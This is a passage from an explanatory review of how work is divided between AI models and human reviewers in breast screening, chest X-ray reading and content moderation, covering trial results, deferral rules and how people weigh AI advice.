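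The safety net in PRAIM is a good way to use a model's strengths without encouraging over-reliance, because radiologists give their own answer before they see an alert. They saw alerts for 2,233 scans and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of the alerts they rejected may also have been correct. Each alert leaves a record of the reader's own answer and the model's, and with later follow-up these records could show what readers tend to miss.

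The "normal" tag works differently, since radiologists see it before they read a scan. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. They still recalled 1,905 women with tagged scans in the AI group, 20 of whom had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, radiologists would have had 57% less to read. Compared with the control group, the weighted recall rate would have been 15% lower, and the weighted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher, instead of 17.6%.

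A screening programme in Córdoba tested this kind of automation in practice. Radiologists' workload fell by almost two thirds, and the programme found more cancers, but the recall rate rose by about 15%. Both increases occurred with ordinary mammograms and not with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of X-ray. Detection figures can't show how many cancers the software missed among the unread scans, because those cancers will appear only as interval cancers or at the next screening.

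In another live study, *GEMINI* in Aberdeen, two people read each woman's scans as usual and software looked for cancers they had missed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that routine reading of 10,889 women's scans found 106 cancers and that AI support found 11 more. A coding error kept another 4,992 women's images from reaching the software, and the software's exclusion criteria ruled out a further 1,260 women. A programme that cuts its staff in expectation of AI would still need people to read such scans. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* mentions other randomised trials under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

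### Dividing the work by the model's uncertainty

A model can also output a measure of certainty separately from its risk score. Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands tried this on 41,469 past mammograms, as described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). Their model estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region, where entropy measures how far a probability is from a definite yes or no. If the model was certain, it decided alone whether to recall the woman. Otherwise two radiologists read the scan.

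The researchers set the thresholds using scans from half of the women and tested them on scans from the other half. The model decided 38% of the scans. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 under double reading, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The model separated cancerous from normal scans much better when its predictions were certain. The area under its ROC curve, the chance that it scores a random cancer above a random normal scan, was 0.96 on those scans and 0.87 on the rest. Its sensitivity on the certain scans was still slightly below the radiologists', at 85.4% compared with 88.9%.

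This is a reject option, so it doesn't depend on the radiologists' accuracy. In Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom says that radiologists also made more mistakes on the scans the model was uncertain about. The rule therefore saved work by removing scans that were easy for both the model and the radiologists, leaving radiologists the harder ones. That can make sense in a programme short of staff, but it is a poor way to correct human errors. The strategy would also have left 19% of recalls to the software alone, while most women prefer at least one radiologist to look at their scan.

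### When readers overrule a correct recall

Triage by risk and a rule fitted to readers' errors can treat the same scan in opposite ways. MASAI gave the highest-scoring scans to two radiologists because those scans were the most likely to show cancer. CoDoC lets the model recall women with such scans without a reader if the records show that clinicians would wrongly clear too many of them. Adding readers helps only with cancers that readers recognise when they look carefully.

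*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) shows how often readers dismiss a correct warning. The study used the records of 45,602 women at two London centres, replaced the second reader with software, and had 22 readers arbitrate as they would in practice. Before arbitration, the first reader or the software had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers and 34.0% of the cancers found at the next screening round. After arbitration, 8.8% and 8.1% were still flagged. With two human readers, arbitration reduced the share flagged from 15.4% to 5.9% for interval cancers and from 12.8% to 5.5% for next-round cancers. Using the software as second reader roughly doubled the number of early warnings, but arbitration removed most of that advantage.

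The arbitrators had good reasons to be sceptical. In the AI arm, they spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall and dismissed about 117 cancers, or one cancer for every 33 false alarms. They overruled 93 correct recalls by the software. Experts had marked the location of the cancer in 84 of these cases. In 36 of the 84, the software had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who checked there would have found no cancer. In another 24, the software had marked only the cancer, so better explanations, or a rule that identifies trustworthy warnings, might have prevented some of these errors.

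Overall, the arrangement was no less accurate than two human readers. It cut initial readings by 46% but raised arbitrations by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimate that it would cut reading time by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

No live trial described here fitted its rule to readers' errors, so the evidence for CoDoC's approach remains retrospective. A CoDoC deferral region is a range of scores, so if the software's scores shift or the manufacturer updates the model, different scans go to clinicians and the hospital has to fit the rule again. When researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 British sites for *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), its scores had shifted enough that they needed to recalibrate the thresholds. In PRAIM, the manufacturer updated the underlying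 models three times.

As with other learned deferral rules, refitting requires clinicians to keep reading a random sample of the scans that the model now decides. This would also give them some practice on those cases. The sample has to be large because cancer is rare. At 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women, 4,000 random scans contain about 26 cancers, the same number as in CoDoC's smallest tuning set.

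## Chest X-rays: why radiologists gained little from accurate advice

Under CoDoC, clinicians read the deferred scans without seeing the model's output. Most approved diagnostic software instead assists the radiologist, who still reads every scan. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested such assistance in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* and found that an AI more accurate than most radiologists did not improve the radiologists' average performance.

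### The experiment

The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

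The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 X-rays. It takes only the image as input and gives a probability for each possible finding. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 example predictions and a summary of the model's accuracy, and had to answer questions about how it worked. For each finding, they stated a probability and, unless they had ruled it out, whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

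The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists read X-rays from 15 patients in each of the four conditions and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier answers. The other 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeat readings in the last two versions show how the AI's prediction changes a radiologist's judgement of the same image.

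Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists at another hospital to read all 324 cases. The researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' probability estimates for it averaged above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with this panel, which could be wrong.

### Useful history, unhelpful predictions

The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI's area under the ROC curve was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's predictions with the probabilities the radiologists gave without AI help reached 0.88, so the radiologists had some information that the AI lacked.

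When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but no closer to the panel's verdicts. Without the AI's predictions or the patient's clinical history, the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the verdict (counted as 0 or 1) was 0.226. The AI's predictions increased the gap by 0.003, which is well within chance, and made readings about 4% slower. The clinical history reduced the gap by 0.009, or 4%.

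The average combines gains and losses. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and hurt when it gave a mid-range probability. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Too few patients had predictions above 80% to show how radiologists respond when the AI is confident that a finding is present.

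Some of these results depend on using the panel as the standard. When the researchers used the average judgement of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% or 48% of radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the history. The lack of an average benefit from the AI is more robust. Under the alternative standards, the AI's effect on the gap ranged from a reduction of 0.006 to an increase of 0.019. The benefit of the history is less certain, because the panel had read the same notes, which could have brought its answers closer to those of the radiologists who saw the history. The benefit disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray.

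### Two errors in weighing advice

More information cannot hurt, on average, someone who combines it correctly. To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how they changed their minds. It uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(odds with advice) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds).

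The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the AI's prediction points to the finding. It is how often the AI makes that prediction for patients who have the finding, divided by how often it does so for patients who don't. The weight b measures how much the radiologist relies on the AI, and d measures how much they rely on their own judgement. Both equal 1 for a radiologist who combines the evidence correctly.

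A radiologist can give the AI too little weight, so that b is smaller than d. The researchers call this automation neglect. A radiologist can also use the wrong likelihood ratio. Because the AI and the radiologist look at the same image, the radiologist's own estimate already includes part of what the AI detects. The correct ratio therefore compares only patients about whom the radiologist had the same evidence. Using the ratio for all patients treats the two readings as independent, an error the researchers call signal dependence neglect.

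The best-fitting version of the model includes both errors, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction about a quarter of its proper weight and treated it as independent of their own reading. The accept-or-solve rule instead assumes that reviewers treat the AI's stated confidence as accurate.

A hypothetical patient shows how the errors differ. Suppose 15% of all patients have a certain finding, and the AI gives this patient a calibrated probability of 30%. The radiologist's unaided estimate is 45%, and they recommend follow-up when their estimate is 50% or more. Among past patients with the same image evidence and AI prediction, 35% had the finding.

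| How the radiologist uses the AI's prediction | Resulting probability | Follow-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 45% | no |
| Combines it correctly | 35% | no |
| Under-weights it (b = 0.26) | 42% | no |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 67% | yes |
| Treats it as independent and under-weights it (b = 0.26) | 51% | yes |

For this patient, the AI's prediction of 30% is evidence against the finding, because the AI examined the same image that made the radiologist suspicious and gave a lower probability than the radiologist's. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent counts it as evidence for the finding, because 30% is twice the average for all patients. This multiplies the odds by 2.4 and raises the radiologist's estimate from 45% to 67%. Even with a weight of only 0.26 on the prediction, the radiologist recommends follow-up for a patient who probably doesn't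 need it.

Under-weighting alone cannot do this. If radiologists use the correct ratio and give their own judgement full weight (d = 1), under-weighting moves their estimate in the right direction but not far enough. Whenever this smaller move changes a decision, the full correction would have changed it too. The radiologist loses some of the benefit of the advice but never does worse than without it. (Over-weighting could also do harm, by moving the estimate too far, but these radiologists did not over-weight the AI on average.)

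The repeat readings fit this account. In 22.5% of them, treating the prediction as independent would move the estimate in the wrong direction, and the AI increased the gap between the estimate and the panel's verdict by 0.042. In another 25.1%, it would move the estimate in the right direction without exaggerating the strength of the evidence, and the AI reduced the gap by 0.095. In the rest, the direction would be right but the strength exaggerated, and the AI increased the gap by 0.032. Weighted by their frequency, these effects almost cancel out.

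The evidence that radiologists treated the readings as independent is stronger than the evidence for under-weighting. Radiologists' stated probabilities were not always calibrated, and when the researchers corrected for this, the weights became almost equal (b = 0.60 and d = 0.64). The version with independent readings still fitted best.

### Who should read which X-ray

Agarwal and colleagues next calculated whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. As with CoDoC, the choice depends only on the AI's output. The calculation adds the cost of errors to the cost of a radiologist's time, which they set at $10 per patient.

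For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. The division of cases with the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 of radiologist time per patient compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case.

The best division of cases would be very different if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. They would then always benefit from seeing the AI's prediction, so no case would go to a radiologist without it. If a missed finding costs $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would reach the same answer, and radiologists who see the prediction would decide the rest. Hiding the prediction therefore prevents a reasoning error but also withholds useful information. Better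 training for radiologists might achieve more, but the experiment did not test any. Software could also combine the prediction with the radiologist's unaided probability, although radiologists might change what they report once they know how it will be used.

The calculation covers one finding at a time. A real X-ray can show many, and leaving airspace opacity to the AI saves little time if a radiologist still has to open the image to look for a fracture. Like the CoDoC simulations, the calculation also assumes that radiologists would read a harder mix of cases just as well.

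### How general the result is

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The chest X-ray result is therefore unusual in that radiologists gained little from the advice, but typical in that radiologists with AI didn't outperform the better of the two.

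The outcome depended strongly on who was better at the task. The team beat both the people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people detected fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time, and the team scored 69%, below the AI's 73%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that a weak reviewer can correct fewer of the AI's errors and has more chances to spoil its correct answers.

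In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average gain over the better of the two working alone was 0.22, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, covers generative AI and an almost entirely different set of studies. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies tested the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways, and the researchers call for controlled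 experiments to test it.

#### Prostate and brain scans

Newer studies also find that radiologists with AI assistance are more accurate than unaided ones but less accurate than the AI alone. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists to diagnose prostate cancer from 75 MRI scans and checked the diagnoses against biopsies. The radiologists were right 63.2% of the time alone and 66.2% after seeing the model's answer, while the model was right 69.3% of the time.

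Radiologists and the model could have been much more accurate as a team. The average radiologist disagreed with the model on 22.6 of the 75 scans. Given their accuracies, the radiologist must have been right on about 9 of these and the model on about 13.6. The opportunity was therefore 12%, and an oracle would have scored 81%. But radiologists switched to the model's answer in only a fifth of the disagreements. When they kept their own answer, they were right 44% of the time, which did not meet Campagner and colleagues' condition for beating the model.

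At least a month later, Chen and colleagues told each radiologist how accurate they and the model had been, and then showed the model's answer from the start of each case. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, assisted accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 65.7% in the first round and 70.0% for the model alone. The radiologists now knew that the model was better overall, but not which of its answers to trust. This model also outlined suspected tumours, as LYNA did on lymph-node slides, so giving reviewers something to check does not guarantee complementarity. A majority vote of all eight assisted radiologists beat the model in the first round, by 73.3% to 69.3%, but not in the second. Few hospitals could afford eight readers per scan.

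In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) also tried the reverse arrangement, in which the model receives the radiologist's answer and confidence and makes the final decision. Eleven radiologists predicted from ordinary MRI scans whether a tumour would show up after an injection of contrast dye. Each score is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

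| Who decides | Without the other's answer | With the other's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 69.8% | 74.3% |
| Model | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The model with a radiologist's input scored highest, which suggests that software may combine the two judgements better than people do. But its lead over the model alone was only 1.7 points, well inside the margin of error, and each case still took a radiologist's time. Radiologists also don't usually make this prediction, so the study is weak evidence about tasks they practise every day.

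In breast imaging, the meta-analysis *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* also found no significant improvement from assistance for either junior or senior radiologists.

### Can a system fit one radiologist?

An average effect near zero could mean that the AI helps some radiologists and harms others. In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of radiologists did better with the AI on the two main findings. If a hospital could identify these radiologists in advance, it could show predictions only to them.

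It has proved difficult to predict which radiologists will benefit from AI assistance. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the participants across 15 diagnostic tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit. Accuracy without the AI didn't either, so a hospital can't simply give the tool to its least accurate radiologists.

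Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analyzed all 227 radiologists and added a measure of calibration, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Average accuracy on the 15 tasks rose slightly with the AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 points more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 points more. This makes sense, because radiologists who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to take advice. However, the calibration result was not statistically significant under a more detailed measure of calibration or in a subsample of 140 radiologists.

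A developer could instead measure each radiologist's response directly, but this takes many readings. In Martin's data, the gain on a single patient had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so estimating one radiologist's average gain to within a point either way would require about 350 patients, each read with and without the AI. Since the average gain was only half a point, even that many patients might not show whether the AI helps. Fitting one rule to a group of radiologists, as CoDoC does, requires far fewer readings from each. A separate rule for each reviewer is more realistic when the reviewer has a large, specific weakness or when routine work already produces the necessary records.

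### The case for separate roles

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI". One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, developed this idea with the physician-scientist Eric Topol in a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. As RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* reports, they argue that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, and propose three ways to separate the work:

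- the AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan;
- the radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up;
- the AI decides some cases, radiologists decide others, and the two share the rest.

The first two avoid the problem of combining two opinions, because the AI and the radiologist do different jobs. The chest X-ray experiment also gives some support to the first, since clinical history was the information that helped. But those radiologists saw the actual notes and test results, and an AI summary could omit or misstate something. Only the third resembles the division Agarwal and colleagues calculated, and it is the one that leaves some patients without a human reader.

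The proposal meets most resistance on this point. Shortly before the editorial, the radiologist Nina Kottler told Radiology Today that patients do not want AI systems to provide their care autonomously, and that the task is to make collaboration work better. She also accepted that the AI might lead in some tasks, such as triage, and the radiologist in others, such as complex or rare diseases. That brings her position closer to that of Rajpurkar and Topol, who do not recommend full automation either and want hospitals to test each arrangement in pilot programmes before relying on it.

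Another objection is that radiologists may learn to use advice better with practice. Participants in the chest X-ray experiment had little experience with this AI and never found out which of its predictions were right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who used software to detect blood clots in the lungs as part of their normal work. They rejected 30% of the software's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second. Individual radiologists still differed widely after five years, with some rejecting half of the positive findings and others almost none.

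The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it can't show whether the radiologists had learned when the software was right or had stopped questioning it. Death rates among patients stayed about the same, but they are too crude a measure to distinguish the two. If the radiologists were learning, strictly separating their role from the software's would give up a benefit that comes with practice. Growing over-reliance would instead make the case for separate roles stronger than the chest X-ray experiment suggests.

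## Content review: queues, delays and disputed labels

Radiologists still argue about whether software should decide any case alone. Social media platforms have had little choice but to allow it, because they receive far more posts than people can read. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures showing that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

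### How platforms divide the posts

A common design uses two thresholds on a classifier's estimate of how harmful a post is. The platform removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to moderators.

Software makes a large and growing share of these decisions. In the last quarter of 2025, automation accounted for 87% of the 175.3 million videos that TikTok removed worldwide, according to IT-Online's summary of the company's enforcement report. In the next quarter, it accounted for 97% of 184.0 million, IT-Online reported. In both quarters, the number of videos TikTok reinstated after further review was about 4.8% of the number it removed. Some removals need no person at any stage. For example, the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* for a text post uploaded to TikTok in May 2026 lists both the detection and the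 decision as automated.

Error rates depend heavily on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram, but most of those posts were never at risk of removal. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is more informative. Particle News' *Meta reports 90% drop in enforcement mistakes* gives Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025 as above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake, or more than 52 million in three months. Meta reported that the number of false positives more than doubled in the following quarter.

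Meta is giving newer AI systems more of its content review and relying less on outside contractors. According to daily.dev's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams in early tests and cut error rates by over 60%. People will still oversee high-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

### Posts that wait in a queue

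Learning-to-defer methods usually treat each case separately, as if the reviewer answered immediately. In a moderation queue, reviewing one post delays the others, and a harmful post keeps attracting views while it waits.

Suppose a moderator needs 10 minutes per post, and two posts arrive at almost the same time. Each stays up for an hour unless the moderator removes it. The first is a possible insult, with a 50% chance of breaking the rules and 10 views a minute. The second is a possible scam, with a 20% chance of breaking the rules and 200 views a minute. On average, the possible insult gets 5 harmful views a minute and the possible scam gets 40.

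| What the moderator reviews | Harmful views of the insult | Harmful views of the scam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insult, then the scam | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| Only the scam | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| The scam, then the insult | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Deferring the insult and reviewing it first prevents 250 harmful views of the insult but adds 400 of the scam, so the platform would do better not to defer the insult. A rule that ranks posts by the classifier's uncertainty would still put the insult first, because a 50% chance is as uncertain as a prediction can be.

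Lykouris and Weng built such delays into a model of deferral. For each kind of post, r is the expected harm per minute if nobody reviews it and the platform makes the better guess about whether to keep or remove it. (Wrongly removing a harmless post also counts as harm.) If people view the post for ℓ minutes, leaving it unreviewed costs r × ℓ. Their rule, BACID, defers a post if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q,

where Q is the number of posts of the same kind already waiting and β is a constant. In the example, r × ℓ is 300 for the insult and 2,400 for the scam. If β is 0.01, BACID defers an insult only if no more than 3 are waiting, and a scam if no more than 24 are. When a moderator is free, the system picks from the kind with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly moderators can review it. More harmful kinds can build up longer queues, so they get more of the moderators' time.

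Lykouris and Weng show what happens without such a rule when one post arrives every minute and a moderator can review only half of them. An ideal schedule reviews half the posts immediately and loses an average of 0.5 × r × ℓ per post. A platform that defers nothing loses twice as much. If it defers everything, the queue grows until most posts are no longer active by the time anyone reads them, and the loss is at least a third above the ideal. In both cases, the excess loss grows in proportion to ℓ. With BACID, it grows only with the square root of ℓ, and Lykouris and Weng prove that no fixed deterministic rule can guarantee a slower rate. In a simulation where the number of moderators alternated between nine and two, BACID stayed close to the ideal, and rules that ignored the queue did much worse.

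The queue also determines what the classifier learns, because moderators' decisions become its training data. In another of their examples, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the system lacks the figure for videos. The queue of text posts is always longer, so no moderator ever reviews a video, and the system leaves all the videos up. Their remedy is a priority queue that holds one post at a time and is reserved for kinds of post on which the classifier has too little data.

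BACID fits the system to the moderators' available time but assumes they never make mistakes. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) accounts for both errors and workload, but not for the harm a case does while it waits. Its method divides a batch of cases, such as a day's work, between a classifier and several reviewers. One model estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, and a solver finds the best division within each reviewer's workload limit.

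The best way to divide cases among moderators may not give each case to the person most likely to judge it correctly. Suppose moderator A has a 95% chance of being right about one post and 90% about another, while moderator B's chances are 90% and 60%. If each has time for only one post, A should take the second and B the first. The expected number of correct decisions is then 1.8, compared with 1.55 if they swapped.

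Alves and colleagues tested the method on bank-account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts, and it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The method needs only one reviewer's answer per training case, which suits organisations where a single person handles each case. They trained the classifier separately because a jointly trained one would do badly on the cases it has to take over when staff are absent. This is a strong argument against joint training wherever staffing changes from day to day.

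### When annotators disagree about the right answer

No test can settle whether a post is hateful, so developers usually treat the majority vote of a few annotators as the truth. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that 42.6% of the annotator disagreements in HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, were about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. A model trained on majority labels was right on about 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and 58% of those where they disagreed.

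Some of this drop is unavoidable, because when three annotators split two to one, each matches the majority only two thirds of the time on average. The model's confidence is a bigger problem for deferral. It averaged 71% on errors at the boundary between hateful and offensive, so a rule based on confidence could keep many disputed posts away from moderators. A second model, with a separate output for each annotator, was only 50% confident in its errors there. Its accuracy fell further on disputed posts, by 28 points, but a deferral rule could catch its mistakes more easily.

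Majority labels can do further damage in learning to defer because they also determine when a moderator counts as wrong. Suppose 100 harmless posts contain a dialect expression that outsiders misread as offensive 60% of the time. If three outsiders label each post independently, their majority vote will mark about 65 of the posts as offensive. A moderator who knows the dialect and judges all 100 correctly will have a recorded accuracy of 35%, while a model that wrongly flags every post will score 65%. A deferral rule trained on these labels will then learn to send such posts to the model instead of the moderator.

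People from the affected community do not always agree either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) concerns slurs that a targeted group has reclaimed for its own use, and argues that automated moderation fails to capture the range of attitudes within communities. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes an alternative, jury learning, which models each annotator and bases its prediction on a panel that someone has explicitly chosen. This makes clear whose judgement the system is applying, though it doesn't settle who is right.

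Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, tested deferral with real people who disagreed. They had 170 crowdworkers judge whether 1,471 tweets were offensive, with about ten workers judging each tweet. Software classified half of the tweets as African-American English. Agreement among the workers was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual workers matched an earlier study's labels between 38% and 98% of the time, and 77% on average.

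Their system trains a classifier jointly with a set of weights that determine how much each worker's answer counts for a given tweet. It reached 85% accuracy, compared with 78% for the classifier alone. Accuracy rose from 80% to 83% on tweets in African-American English and from 76% to 87% on the others. However, a majority vote of the workers matched the earlier labels about 87% of the time, so learning the weights seems to have given no improvement over counting votes.

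The workers also appeared to specialise by dialect, but the differences could be due to chance. Ninety-two workers were more accurate on tweets that were not in African-American English, by an average of 8.5 points, and 75 were more accurate on tweets that were, by an average of 7.1 points. Each worker judged only 50 to 100 tweets, so chance alone would produce average differences of roughly 7 to 10 points. A platform has good reason to send dialect posts to moderators who know the dialect, but to identify them it would need to ask moderators which dialects they know or collect many more decisions from each person.

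### Choosing where to trust the model

Moderators can also choose which posts to leave to a model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had people write keyword rules in advance. The system reported a comment only if it contained one of the keywords and the model also judged it toxic. Reddit moderators already write keyword rules for a tool called AutoModerator, but a keyword rule alone catches every comment containing the word. With the model's check, even "you" can be a useful keyword, because the model was good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

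The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers and analysed the results of 234. Each searched through comments and wrote at least ten rules. A quarter wrote plain keyword rules without seeing the model's predictions, and the rest saw the predictions, some with explanations. Half of the participants worked on Wikipedia comments similar to the model's training data, and the others on Reddit comments, where the model was much less accurate.

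On both sites, the participants' rules gave higher precision than the model alone. The combination also beat plain keyword rules on Wikipedia but not on Reddit, so it showed complementarity in precision only on Wikipedia. A list of the words that most often influenced the model helped participants write rules faster. On Reddit, however, it lowered the precision of their combined rules, probably because it led them to pick swear words that also appear in many harmless comments.

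Precision doesn't count the toxic comments that no rule covers, and a dozen keywords will miss many of them. But the method is practical because it requires neither retraining the model nor records of moderators' errors. It also gives moderators control over a model they might otherwise reject. When Lai and colleagues tried a version of their model on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because of false alarms.

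A platform can instead let the model's uncertainty determine what moderators read. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared this with the common practice of reviewing the comments with the highest toxicity scores. If p is the model's probability that a comment is toxic, its uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. When a moderator who is always right reads a share α of the comments,

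team accuracy = model accuracy + α × review efficiency,

where review efficiency is the share of the reviewed comments that the model got wrong. If moderators read 10% of comments and the model was wrong about 40% of those, review adds 4 points. Reading the most toxic-looking comments first can waste effort, because the model is usually right about them.

Kivlichan and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia comments and tested them on other comments from Wikipedia and from news sites. Choosing comments for review by the model's uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On Wikipedia, it also improved the system's ability to separate toxic from harmless comments more than any change to the model did. The efficiency gain disappeared when moderators could read a large share of the comments, and it did so at a smaller share on the news sites, where only about 2.5%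 of comments were toxic.

These experiments simulated a moderator who never erred. The rule is a reject option that would work the same way for any moderator, and it misses errors the model makes with confidence. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that these errors may involve reclaimed words and posts that argue against hate speech. The posts that most need a moderator's knowledge of dialect or context may therefore never reach a moderator.

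A newer way to find disputed posts is to compare the judgements of several AI agents, which can all run on the same model. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses a panel of language-model agents to assess each post, then examines how the agents disagree as well as how much. This method was better at identifying posts that human annotators disagreed about than measures of the amount of disagreement alone. The researchers have not yet tested whether it helps human moderators make better decisions or saves them time.

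If moderators would split two to one on a post, sending it to only one of them makes the outcome depend on who is on duty. A panel would make decisions more consistent, and a clearer policy might prevent some of the disagreement. Muhumuza and colleagues favour dealing with disagreement when people label the data, after three attempts to correct for it later failed to restore accuracy on disputed posts.

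## When the deferred cases or the working day change the reviewer

A moderator's decision about a disputed post may depend on which posts they have just seen and how long they have been working. Standard learning-to-defer methods ignore both factors because they assume a reviewer's accuracy is fixed.

### Deferred sets with too much of one class

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) examined which cases three deferral methods pass to the reviewer. The first method is a reject option based on the model's confidence. The second compares the model's confidence with a prediction of whether the reviewer will be right. The third uses the realizable-consistent loss that Mozannar and colleagues proposed in 2023.

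They first tested the methods on chest X-rays, where only 3.2% of the training images showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). When the methods deferred about a tenth of all X-rays (90% coverage), they deferred 48%, 46% and 38% of those with a pneumothorax. Models tend to be less confident on classes that are rare in their training data, so deferring more of these cases is sensible if the reviewer is better at them.

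If pneumothorax is as rare in new patients as in the training data, most of the deferred X-rays don't show it. Out of 1,000 X-rays, 32 show a pneumothorax, and 12 to 15 of these are among the 100 that go to the radiologist. The condition is therefore four or five times as common in the deferred set as among all the X-rays.

The deferred sets became much more lopsided when the researchers removed examples of one class from the training data. With galaxy images, that class's share of the deferred set rose from about half to about 90% under two of the three methods, and from 46% to 67% under the method that compares confidence. With tweets, the share rose from about half to about 90% under all three. A platform could face the same problem if a kind of post was rare in its training data but is common in its current traffic.

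### How the mix affected people's answers

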